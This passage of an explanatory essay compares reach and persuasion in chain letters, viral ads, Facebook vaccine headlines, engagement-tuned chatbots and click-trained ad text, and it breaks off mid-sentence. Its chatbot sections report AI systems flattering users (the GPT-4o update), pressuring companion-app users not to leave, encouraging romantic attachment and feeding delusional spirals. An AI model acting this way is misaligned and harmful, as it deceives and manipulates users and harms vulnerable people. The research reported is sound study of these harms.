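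A joke about Jabba would plausibly work better on someone who knew the line it mocked. But the study does not report how many people who never posted a parody also had a friend who posted the health-care version, and that version was so common that the share may be large. *Competition and Success in the Meme Pool* (Coscia, 2013) did find that some picture memes on the website Quickmeme rose together while others competed, but it measured visitors' ratings rather than copies.

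### Paper letters and the share button

Some of the Facebook posts were traditional chain letters. One threatened readers that a dead girl with a knife would appear beside their beds unless they copied the text to five more sites. Another promised a kiss or an invitation to go out. Someone pasted the two together in October 2011, and people copied the result over 300 times.

The promise of a reward for copying is much older than Facebook. Scientific American's *Share This* mentions an ancient Egyptian text that promised the reader a place on the boat of the god Ra for copying an image. Paper chain letters of the twentieth century required much more work than a Facebook post, commonly 20 copies. One reader quoted on Bennett, Li and Ma's *Chain Letters Home Page* (1999) compared receiving one to getting an overdue bill for about $20. She never sent the copies, but she kept the letter taped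 to her wall for ten years or more.

A paper letter needed very few people to comply, because each one who did sent so many copies. In VanArsdale's example, every 100 letters lead to another 100 a week later. If a new phrase persuades one more recipient in 100 to send 20 copies, those 100 letters lead to 120 the next week. Circulation then doubles in less than a month, so the phrase could take over even if 99% of recipients ignored it.

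The two media also favoured different appeals. After 1978, the leading paper letters in VanArsdale's archive no longer listed their senders, and most arrived without a return address. Threats and promises of luck work well enough in an anonymous letter. A Facebook status appeared to friends under the user's own name, which probably explains why "proud to be a" did well there but would have been of little use in an anonymous letter.

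A share button prevents most of the mutations, and *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) treats copying and pasting as obsolete on social networks that have one. People still copy and paste some text, including prompts that recreate a chatbot persona. They also kept asking readers to pass posts on after share buttons arrived. Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, give "reshare if you agree" as an example of a proven tactic that people starting new posts are likely to borrow.

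Cheng and colleagues studied 98 of the largest chains of sharing on Facebook between 2014 and 2016. Ordinary reshares needed about 79 exposures for each person who took part. Challenges in which people nominated their friends by name, such as the Ice Bucket Challenge, needed about 6, even though taking part meant making a video. It is more awkward to refuse a friend in public than to scroll past a reshared picture. But nominations reached far fewer people at each step, and the most successful chains of both kinds had a reproduction number of about 1.8.

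Facebook eventually began to act against such requests. In December 2017 it announced that it would demote posts that used "engagement bait" and cut reach further for pages that did so repeatedly (Facebook, 2017). Snopes (2017) lists examples including "share baiting", in which a post offers a prize or another inducement for sharing it.

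## Viral advertisements and vaccine stories: views multiplied by effect per view

Facebook's records of the health-care post show how often people copied it, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. An advertiser or a health agency needs to know both, because a message's total effect on opinion is the number of exposures multiplied by the average effect of each one. A message can fail because few people see it or because it has little effect on those who do.

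Counting views is fairly easy, but measuring the effect of a view takes a controlled experiment. Researchers have combined view counts with measured effects in a study of video advertisements and in another of news stories about COVID-19 vaccines.

### Four hundred video advertisements

A company usually pays each time its advertisement appears. With a "viral" advertisement, it posts a video online and hopes that viewers will send it to their friends, which costs the company nothing. A viral advertisement could be more persuasive than an ordinary one, because people who share it probably like it, or less persuasive, because the company may have had to leave out much of the sales pitch to make it worth sharing.

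Tucker (2014), in *The Reach and Persuasiveness of Viral Video Ads*, tested which of these was true. Visible Measures, a company that tracks online videos, gave her the view counts of 400 campaigns from 2010 for consumer goods such as snacks, clothes and electronics. The videos for 396 of them were still on YouTube. These videos had between 57 and 37.8 million views, with an average of about 778,000.

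She then recruited about 60 people per campaign through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A random half watched the campaign's video, and the other half watched an advertisement for something else as a placebo. Everyone then rated how likely they were to buy the product in the campaign's video. The test website resembled YouTube but hid view counts and comments, so participants could not judge a video by its popularity. After excluding people who stopped watching early or took the survey twice, Tucker had 24,367 responses.

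Watching an advertisement raised the share of people who said they were likely to buy the product by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The effect was about 40% larger for the less-viewed half of the advertisements than for the more-viewed half. Tucker estimates that an advertisement was about 10% less persuasive for each extra million views, so if one advertisement raised that share by 6.6 points, another with a million more views would raise it by about 5.9.

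These figures describe a pattern across hundreds of advertisements. Each half had only about 30 people, so the measured effect of any single advertisement could easily be wrong by 20 points. The 10% figure is also imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no decline to nearly 20%.

A less persuasive advertisement can still persuade more people. If the first advertisement in the example had 100,000 views, all by different people, it would win about 6,600 would-be buyers, while the second would have 1.1 million views and win about 65,000. Total persuasion keeps rising as long as the percentage gain in views is larger than the percentage loss in effect per view.

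In Tucker's simulation, the total effect stopped rising at three to four million views, a level that only 6% of the campaigns reached. She calls this "a very rough calculation". If it is about right, a bigger audience more than made up for the weaker effect per view in the other 94% of campaigns.

### Why the popular advertisements persuaded less

Familiarity does not seem to explain why popular advertisements did worse in the experiment. Participants who had already seen a video might already want the product, or be sick of it, so another viewing would change little. To check this, Tucker asked participants whether they had seen or heard of the advertisement and repeated the analysis without those who had, and the decline was slightly steeper. The check isn't perfect, because some participants may have forgotten an advertisement they had seen.

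The decline also remained when she controlled for product type, video length, how long the campaign had run and participants' ages. Some companies buy views by advertising the video itself, so she separately examined views of copies that other people had posted. Those views are a closer measure of propagation, and they too were associated with weaker persuasion, although the estimate was less certain.

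The content of the videos offers a better explanation. Participants rated each video for humour, visual appeal and outrageousness. Outrageous videos had more views but were less persuasive. Funny videos also had more views and were, if anything, slightly more persuasive. Visually appealing videos were more persuasive but did not clearly have more views. Tucker suggests that some companies were deliberately outrageous to get attention, and that this did nothing to make people want the product.

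Among videos with similar numbers of views, those with more comments were more persuasive. In the 41% of campaigns where at least one of the five top-rated comments named the product, Tucker found no clear decline in persuasion as views rose, but there was a clear decline in the rest. Viewers who name the product have at least noticed what the video is selling, whereas someone can share a stunt they enjoyed without noticing who paid for it.

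The evidence for these exceptions is uneven. The rates of decline in campaigns with and without a named product differ by only about one standard error, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the gap between more and less outrageous videos. Tucker's finding that outrageousness itself was associated with weaker persuasion is much firmer, because it came from a model that used all the ratings together.

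She assigned viewers to videos at random, so her experiment shows how the advertisements affected the people who watched them. But she did not randomize how many views a video had or how outrageous it was. Companies may resort to stunts when they have little to say about a product, and such a product would be hard to sell with any advertisement. The results therefore don't show that an advertisement becomes 10% less persuasive with each additional million views, or that a company would sell more by making the same video less outrageous.

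The participants also had to watch to the end. On YouTube they could have left after five seconds, and an outrageous video might have kept people who would have skipped a dull one. The experiment therefore measured persuasion among people who watch and excluded any advantage a video has in holding attention. It also relied on stated intentions instead of purchases. Most of the products were already well known, so Tucker could not study whether viral videos make people aware of new products.

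In 2020 Priorities USA, a Democratic campaign group, tested five Lincoln Project advertisements attacking Donald Trump to see whether popularity on Twitter could replace proper advertisement testing. The more viral an advertisement was, the less likely it was to persuade a swing-state voter, according to TheWrap's *Lincoln Project Ads Failed to Turn Battleground State Republicans Into Biden Voters*. Fox News' *Ben Shapiro calls The Lincoln Project an 'incredible grift'* gives the correlation of persuasion with likes and retweets as −0.3. With only five advertisements, that is hard to tell apart from no relationship at all. The result is a good reason not to use retweets as a proxy for persuasion, but it is weak evidence on whether there is a trade-off between popularity and persuasion.

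### Building the product into the story

To find out whether an advertisement's content causes the trade-off, researchers have to change the content themselves. Akpinar and Berger (2017), in *Valuable Virality*, did this by showing the same clips as advertisements for different products. In one clip, foam fills the streets of a city centre. In another, people slide down a huge slope on a raft and fly into a lake. The foam suits an advertisement for hand soap but has little to do with swimwear, and the opposite is true of the lake. The researchers invented a brand called Star and told some participants that it made soap and others that it made swimwear. A third group saw plain informative advertisements that described the products.

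The 140 participants, all students, rated the brand from 1 to 7 before and after watching the advertisement. Between the two ratings, they chatted online with someone they believed was another participant and could choose whether to send that person a link to the advertisement. The first two columns of figures below give the results. The other two assume that each share brings exactly one new viewer and that new viewers behave the same way, which makes the reproduction number equal to the proportion of viewers who passed on the link.

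| Advertisement | Viewers who shared it | Average change in brand rating | Exposures from 100 first viewers | Total rating points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, product part of the story | 70% | +0.96 | 333 | 320 |
| Emotional, product unrelated | 68% | +0.01 | 313 | 3 |
| Informative | 48% | +0.66 | 192 | 127 |

The unrelated clip would reach far more people than the informative advertisement but achieve almost nothing, because each view had almost no effect. When the product was part of the story, people still shared the clip, and it also helped the brand. In another experiment, with 149 students, people who saw the clip with a matching product thought the advertiser was less manipulative and felt they knew more about the brand. Both beliefs were associated with higher brand ratings.

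These results show more clearly than Tucker's that a shareable advertisement can also be persuasive. But they depend on a handful of clips and an invented brand. The groups also averaged fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a drop in sharing of 10 or 15 percentage points.

Akpinar and Berger also looked at 240 real video advertisements from June 2013. Emotional ones were shared more than informative ones, and among the emotional ones, those with a closer link between brand and story were not shared less. The brand was central to the story in only about 20% of the emotional advertisements. Akpinar and Berger think advertisers may be afraid of making the video look too much like an advertisement.

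That fear has some basis. A study by Tellis and colleagues, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *What Drives Sharing of Digital Content*, found that prominent display of brand names reduces sharing. But a logo can stay on the screen throughout a story that has nothing to do with the product. Akpinar and Berger measured the brand's prominence and the product's relevance to the story separately in their 240 videos and found no correlation between them. Larger and longer brand displays went with fewer shares, mainly in the informative advertisements.

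### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Advertisers want both reach and persuasion, but a news headline can persuade people without anyone intending it to. In May 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published a study in *Science* on how links on Facebook affected Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. They estimated the total effect of thousands of links, using experiments to measure persuasion and Facebook's data to measure exposure.

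The first experiment involved 8,603 Americans, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. Participants said how willing they were to be vaccinated, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 false or misleading items that fact-checkers had debunked, and then answered again. Seeing a single item of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, though some items lowered them much more than others. In the second experiment, another 10,122 people followed the same procedure with 90 vaccine articles that were popular on Facebook.

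To find out what made a headline persuasive, the researchers asked other people to rate the headlines on several qualities, including how surprising, plausible and familiar they were and which political party they favoured. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. False headlines tended to do more harm than true ones, but falsity no longer predicted the effect once the researchers accounted for this suggestion of danger. The effects of headlines from mainstream outlets and low-quality sites did not differ significantly.

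The two experiments covered 130 headlines, but Allen, Watts and Rand wanted to estimate the effects of all 13,206 vaccine links that users had publicly shared more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021, when the United States was beginning its vaccination campaign. They combined ratings from ordinary people with language-processing software to predict the effect each of the other headlines would have had in the experiments.

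The last step was to weight each prediction by the number of views. In symbols, the average effect on a Facebook user is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i\,e_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the number of views of link $i$, $e_i$ is the predicted effect of one view, and $N$ is the roughly 233 million Americans who used Facebook.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation had 8.7 million views, or one for every 27 users. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by the 1.5 points from the first experiment, the average loss per user would be about 0.06 points. The researchers' own estimate was 0.05, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Unflagged stories that still suggested vaccines were harmful lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much.

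The unflagged stories had 46 times the total effect of the flagged ones, even though each view of a flagged link did more damage. The difference came entirely from exposure, so the unflagged stories must have had more than 46 times the views, or over 400 million. Flagged links had only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views in the data.

The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story with a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that it had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Even if each view did only a sixth as much damage as a view of a flagged link, this story would have done as much damage as all of them combined. The article described the cause of death as uncertain, but Walsh writes in *Study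 shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* that over 90% of people on social media read only the headline.

Allen gives a similar example from politics in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election reported that somebody had found military ballots in the trash, most of them votes for Trump. The story was true, but the headline did not mention that there were only nine.

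### From a survey to a news feed

The estimate of 2.28 points is much less certain than the count of views. The experiments measured people's stated intentions to get vaccinated, which, as ScienceAlert points out, are not the same as vaccinations. Accounts of the study often fail to distinguish the two. For example, *Studied on social media*, a press release from AAAS, the publisher of *Science*, describes the outcome as vaccine "uptake".

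The researchers also estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical stories. A loss of 2.28 points among 233 million people would be 5.3 million changed intentions, so the lower figure presumably allows for people who would not have acted on their intentions. Allen calls the 3 million figure a "back-of-the-envelope estimate".

The effect of a view on Facebook could be considerably smaller than in the experiments, where participants read a headline because researchers asked them to and answered questions about vaccines straight afterwards. A Facebook user may scroll past the same headline in a second and soon forget it. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) notes that the Facebook estimate extrapolates from a set of headlines, and instead fits an epidemic model to records of tweets and actual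 vaccinations.

Adding up views also assumes that the twelfth sceptical story a person sees has as much effect as the first. Each participant saw one item, but many Facebook users must have seen a dozen or more sceptical stories. Later stories might have had less effect because the reader was already worried, or more because the stories seemed to confirm one another.

These problems affect the total more than the comparison. If every headline had only a fifth of its measured effect in a real feed, both estimates would shrink by four-fifths and the ratio between them would still be 46. Flagged misinformation would have the larger total effect only if the researchers had overestimated the effect of unflagged stories, relative to flagged ones, by a factor of more than 46. That is hard to believe, since the second experiment tested popular articles directly.

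The ratio has a different weakness, because "flagged" does not mean the same as "false". Websites with low credibility ratings had 5.1% of the views, about 16 times as many as the flagged links, and fact-checkers cannot have examined everything on those sites. The data also left out photos, videos and text posts that did not link to another site. VaccineNation describes the estimated harm as a lower bound for that reason, but if false claims were more common in those formats, the ratio would be too high.

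Facebook made flagged links less visible, which partly explains why they had so few views. Without that policy, the more persuasive falsehoods might have reached many more people, so the result doesn't show that removing or demoting misinformation is pointless. Allen recommends that platforms also prioritise checking posts from the people and organisations with the most followers, because a misleading headline does more total harm when it starts with a large audience.

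### When reach matters more, and when persuasion does

In both Tucker's advertisements and the vaccine links, items with more views tended to have less effect per view, and the total effect depended on which of the two varied more. Tucker found that the loss of persuasion eventually cancelled out the gain from more views, while on Facebook differences in views accounted for almost all of the difference in total effect.

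Views usually vary far more than the effect per view. The most popular video in Tucker's study had over 600,000 times as many views as the least popular, while the average effect of a view differed by only about 40% between the more- and less-viewed halves. When views vary this much, someone looking for the items that changed the most minds should start with the view counts. On Facebook, a story several times less persuasive than a typical falsehood could still do more harm if far more people saw it.

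Persuasion matters more when the audience is fixed. A health agency that posts one leaflet to every household, or an advertiser that buys exactly a million views, can increase its total effect only by making the content more persuasive. Persuasion also matters more when comparing items that are already very popular. A video with five million views has 25% more than one with four million, so a 20% lower effect per view cancels the advantage. More views also add little when each one has almost no effect, as with the lake clip in the soap advertisement.

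Reach also differs from propagation. The *Chicago Tribune* had a large audience before anyone shared its story, and companies can buy views for a video that nobody would send to a friend. Neither Tucker nor Allen, Watts and Rand traced who passed an item to whom, so their data cannot be used to calculate a reproduction number or to tell whether the people who shared an item believed it.

A developer who rewarded a content-generating system for views alone would favour the unrelated soap clip over the informative advertisement, if more sharing brought more views. A developer who wanted the largest total effect would also need to predict the effect of each view, as Allen, Watts and Rand did for vaccine headlines. Walsh notes that researchers could use the same method for other outcomes, such as attitudes to a brand or political polarisation. Each new outcome would need its own experiments first.

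## Chatbots tuned for longer conversations and return visits

A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a company can train it to hold that person's attention even if nobody else ever sees what it writes. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, did this openly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that the most important thing to optimise in such a chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is.

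### Learning from the moment a user stops replying

Chai took its labels from what users did in a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, rather than paying people to compare replies. One label recorded whether the conversation continued, and the version that worked best counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. Another label recorded whether the user had pressed a button to ask for a different reply. The company also tried using star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies, but this lengthened conversations much less.

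Chai trained a small reward model to predict the labels and used it to pick the highest-scoring of four drafts each turn. This method, called best-of-n sampling, left the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open language model, with extra training on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Generating sixteen drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but took four times as much computation. Waiting also put users off, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

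Irvine and colleagues tested the reward model on groups of 10,000 new daily users. They report that conversations were up to 70% longer, and user return more than 30% higher, than among users without it. But the label that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on user return. In a month-long test, they measured return as the share of new users still chatting on the thirtieth day.

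| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | User return |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The return figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows may be chance. The difference between the first and last rows is much harder to explain by chance. One possible reason for it is that people sometimes keep typing because a reply was confusing or left something unresolved, which does not make them want to come back. Whatever the reason, keeping a user in a session and bringing the user back are separate achievements, though both count as engagement. Chai did not measure what its users believed or whether they passed anything on.

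Irvine and colleagues also planned to use the newest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn. Makers of general-purpose chatbots, by contrast, often claim not to optimise for time spent, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). But at least one has since put users' reactions directly into a model's training reward.

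### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

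OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account published on 2 May 2025, identified that feedback as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which the update had added as a reward. The update also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time.

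Before its release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees with a reporting team, describe how the company chose the update. Engineers had made many versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In user tests, people preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep conversations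 going. After the release failed, OpenAI went back to a version from March called GG, which was also sycophantic, judging by chief executive Sam Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates.

### What OpenAI rewarded, and why

OpenAI has confirmed that the thumbs ratings were part of the training reward, and has said that it looks at usage patterns when it tests a new model on users. The claim that HH brought more people back each day comes from the four employees. OpenAI did not mention a training reward for longer conversations or return visits in either of its accounts.

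Choosing which version of a chatbot to release can favour engagement even if training never rewards it directly. OpenAI had several finished models and released the one that users liked and returned to. This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the candidates are whole models rather than drafts.

Thumbs ratings reward something slightly different, a user's approval of a single reply, which people may give because the reply is correct or because it flatters them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, comments that including thumbs-up data at all was risky and that he believed the update was the first to use it as an extra reward. It may not have been the first, because OpenAI's April account described such ratings as a normal part of how it shapes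 its models.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted a flattering model, and its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But it did want people to come back, and a spokeswoman told the *Times* that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, after the less validating GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The evidence fits a company that cared about use and trusted approval as a proxy for quality, even if nobody chose flattery as a way of increasing use.

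### Making it harder to say goodbye

Several changes happened at once in the GPT-4o case, but an experiment can isolate one kind of reply. Researchers have done this with companion apps' replies to users who try to leave.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first tested popular apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five commercial apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, 59%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used such pressure. Chai's rate was 13.5%, the lowest of the five, although Chai had openly trained its models for longer conversations. Those models may have changed since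 2023, and the audit can't show whether training, instructions or imitation of human dialogue produced these replies in any of the apps.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read one of the replies in an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The neutral reply was worded slightly differently for this group.

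| Answer to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

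Every tactic kept people longer. Curiosity explained the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages in all the manipulative conditions. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough".

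The last column again shows that a tactic can lengthen conversations while discouraging return visits. Grabbing the user's arm held people for nearly a minute longer than a neutral goodbye but made them much more inclined to give up the app. The unfinished remark held them longest without that effect. A system rewarded for extra messages would learn to use both tactics, while one rewarded for return visits would have reason to drop the arm-grabbing. However, these are intentions about a fictional app, and participants in the chat experiment said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they had no pressing reason to leave.

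The pushier tactics also made people more likely to say they would warn others. The reply spread as an example of bad behaviour when one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the companion "clingy" and "possessive".

### Romance and long conversations

Moore and colleagues studied much longer use, through the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, often after a "delusional spiral" in which user and chatbot built up a false belief together. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly with GPT-4o where the model could be identified. This was too many to read closely, so a language model labelled each message with up to 28 features, such as romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. On a sample, its labels matched the researchers' majority verdict 78% of the time.

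The rest of a conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

This is a correlation, and a fairly loose one, because the researchers compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations. If a share $p$ of a conversation's $N$ messages has gone by, $(1-p)N$ remain, so at any fixed $p$ a longer remainder just means a longer conversation. The finding is therefore that romantic messages turn up in long conversations. Romance may prolong them, long conversations may become romantic, or people who are already attached to a chatbot may both write to it for hours and declare their love. All 19 people also came forward because something had gone wrong, so the logs can't be used to estimate how common this pattern is among ordinary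 users.

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became far more likely to do the same within the next three messages. Some newer models also encourage attachment. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were free to use in April 2026 by having a language model play users who grew steadily more attached to them. Six encouraged the attachment significantly more than they did in control conversations. Models from the same company behaved alike, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter more than a model's size. However, the two models that scored the replies reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons, and simulated users can't show whether real ones would have stayed longer.

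### Liking the chatbot and becoming more certain

A system designed only to hold people's attention can agree with them, while persuasion requires winning over people who disagree, which may annoy them. Several experiments have measured both whether people like an agreeable chatbot and how it affects their opinions.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments that Steve Rathje and colleagues ran with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Hedrih (2026) describes the four groups in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, one with a chatbot instructed to challenge them, and one with a chatbot given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.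 Later experiments added other models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

People preferred the validating chatbots to the challenging ones and saw the validating ones as unbiased. The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while the challenging chatbots reduced both.

To separate the effects of validation and facts, the third experiment had some chatbots give one-sided facts about the topic and others only agree or disagree. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of the facts, while people's enjoyment came from the validation. A chatbot trained for return visits might therefore flatter people a great deal without giving them new reasons to believe anything.

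A study of personal conflicts found a similar pattern. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. In the 2025 preprint of the study, they rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

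But this experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the gap could have opened because the sycophantic model hardened people's views, the other model softened them, or both. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this criticism in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They also point out that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the standard chatbots, which had no special instructions, had no effect on attitudes.

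### Whether hardening a view is persuasion

Suppose someone is 70% sure that gun laws should be stricter and is 90% sure after talking to a chatbot, while similar people in a control group stay at 70%. The chatbot has changed what that person believes, so by the definition used here it has persuaded them, even though it didn't convert them from an opposing view.

The user's existing view determined the direction of the change, though, so the same chatbot would also make an opponent of gun laws more certain. If a supporter moves from 70 to 80 on a 100-point scale and an opponent moves from 30 to 20, both have changed, but their average is still 50. A researcher who compared only the average attitude with a control group's would find no persuasion, so Rathje and colleagues measured how extreme the attitudes were.

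Sycophancy is also of limited use to anyone with a message to promote, because it reinforces what users already believe. A health agency wants frightened people to become less afraid of a vaccine, but a chatbot that confirmed their fears would make them more afraid. Developers who train a model to persuade, by contrast, choose which way it tries to shift people's views.

In some of the cases in the *Times* investigation, the chatbot did more than confirm existing views. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that could break the internet, and told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. Both men may have started with only a vague idea. A long series of agreeable replies can perhaps lead a person to a belief that was absent when the conversation began, but case histories have no control group, and some of these people might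 have developed delusions anyway.

### When flattery doesn't work

Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to give a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet after using it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. The extra-sycophantic version reduced this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite.

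Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users know roughly how much a chatbot flatters them and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments it gives. This is plausible for investment decisions, but users may do it less well when the topic is abortion or a quarrel with a sister, where there is no correct answer to look up and people care more about being right. The study did find similar results for moral and non-moral tasks, but none of the tasks involved a personal conflict.

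People also found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The other experiments found a preference for agreement when they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with one that flattered even more. Together, the results suggest that approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. The GPT-4o update may have gone past that point for many users, although its testers had liked it.

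When people want help with a problem, they may not notice sycophancy. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 novices two chatbots to help them fix faulty machine-learning programs. One went along with the novices' misconceptions, and they did worse with it. They rated the two equally enjoyable and helpful, and 71% noticed no difference. There was no sign that agreement made the chatbot more attractive, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a modest preference.

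*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Many people complained that chatbots' praise wasted their time, and some wrote instructions to stop it. People who were isolated or dealing with trauma often wanted the affirmation. An average across all users can hide both groups. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, but Fortune (2026) reported that they were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold.

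Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but whether users return to a chatbot could depend on how it affects the rest of their lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes research over several weeks in which sycophantic chatbots felt good to use but left people less satisfied with their interactions with others. If that effect is common, a flattering chatbot could bring users back partly by making talking to other people less appealing.

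## Advertising and news text trained on clicks

An advertisement in a feed has only a moment to hold a reader's attention, far less than a chatbot has in a conversation. A click is the quickest sign that the ad worked, and Meta has trained a language model, AdLlama, to write ad text that gets more clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and a ten-week trial of it on Facebook.

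### How Meta trained AdLlama

AdLlama generates text for Text Generation, a feature for people creating advertisements on Meta's platforms. An advertiser enters text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests other versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore these suggestions, and can run up to five versions. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

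Meta trained earlier models behind the feature to imitate advertisements that a larger model or human contractors had rewritten, following instructions such as "make actionable". The models learned what good advertising is supposed to look like, but not how readers responded to it.

For that, Jiang and colleagues used an older tool that lets advertisers test several of their own texts in one advertisement. Click-through rates from unrelated advertisements are hard to compare because they also depend on the picture, the product and the audience. The older tool provided pairs with the same picture, title and targeting settings but different main text. They kept English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the better one, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

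They then trained a reward model on the pairs. It gives each text $y$ a score $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, and the scores determine the probability that one text beats another:

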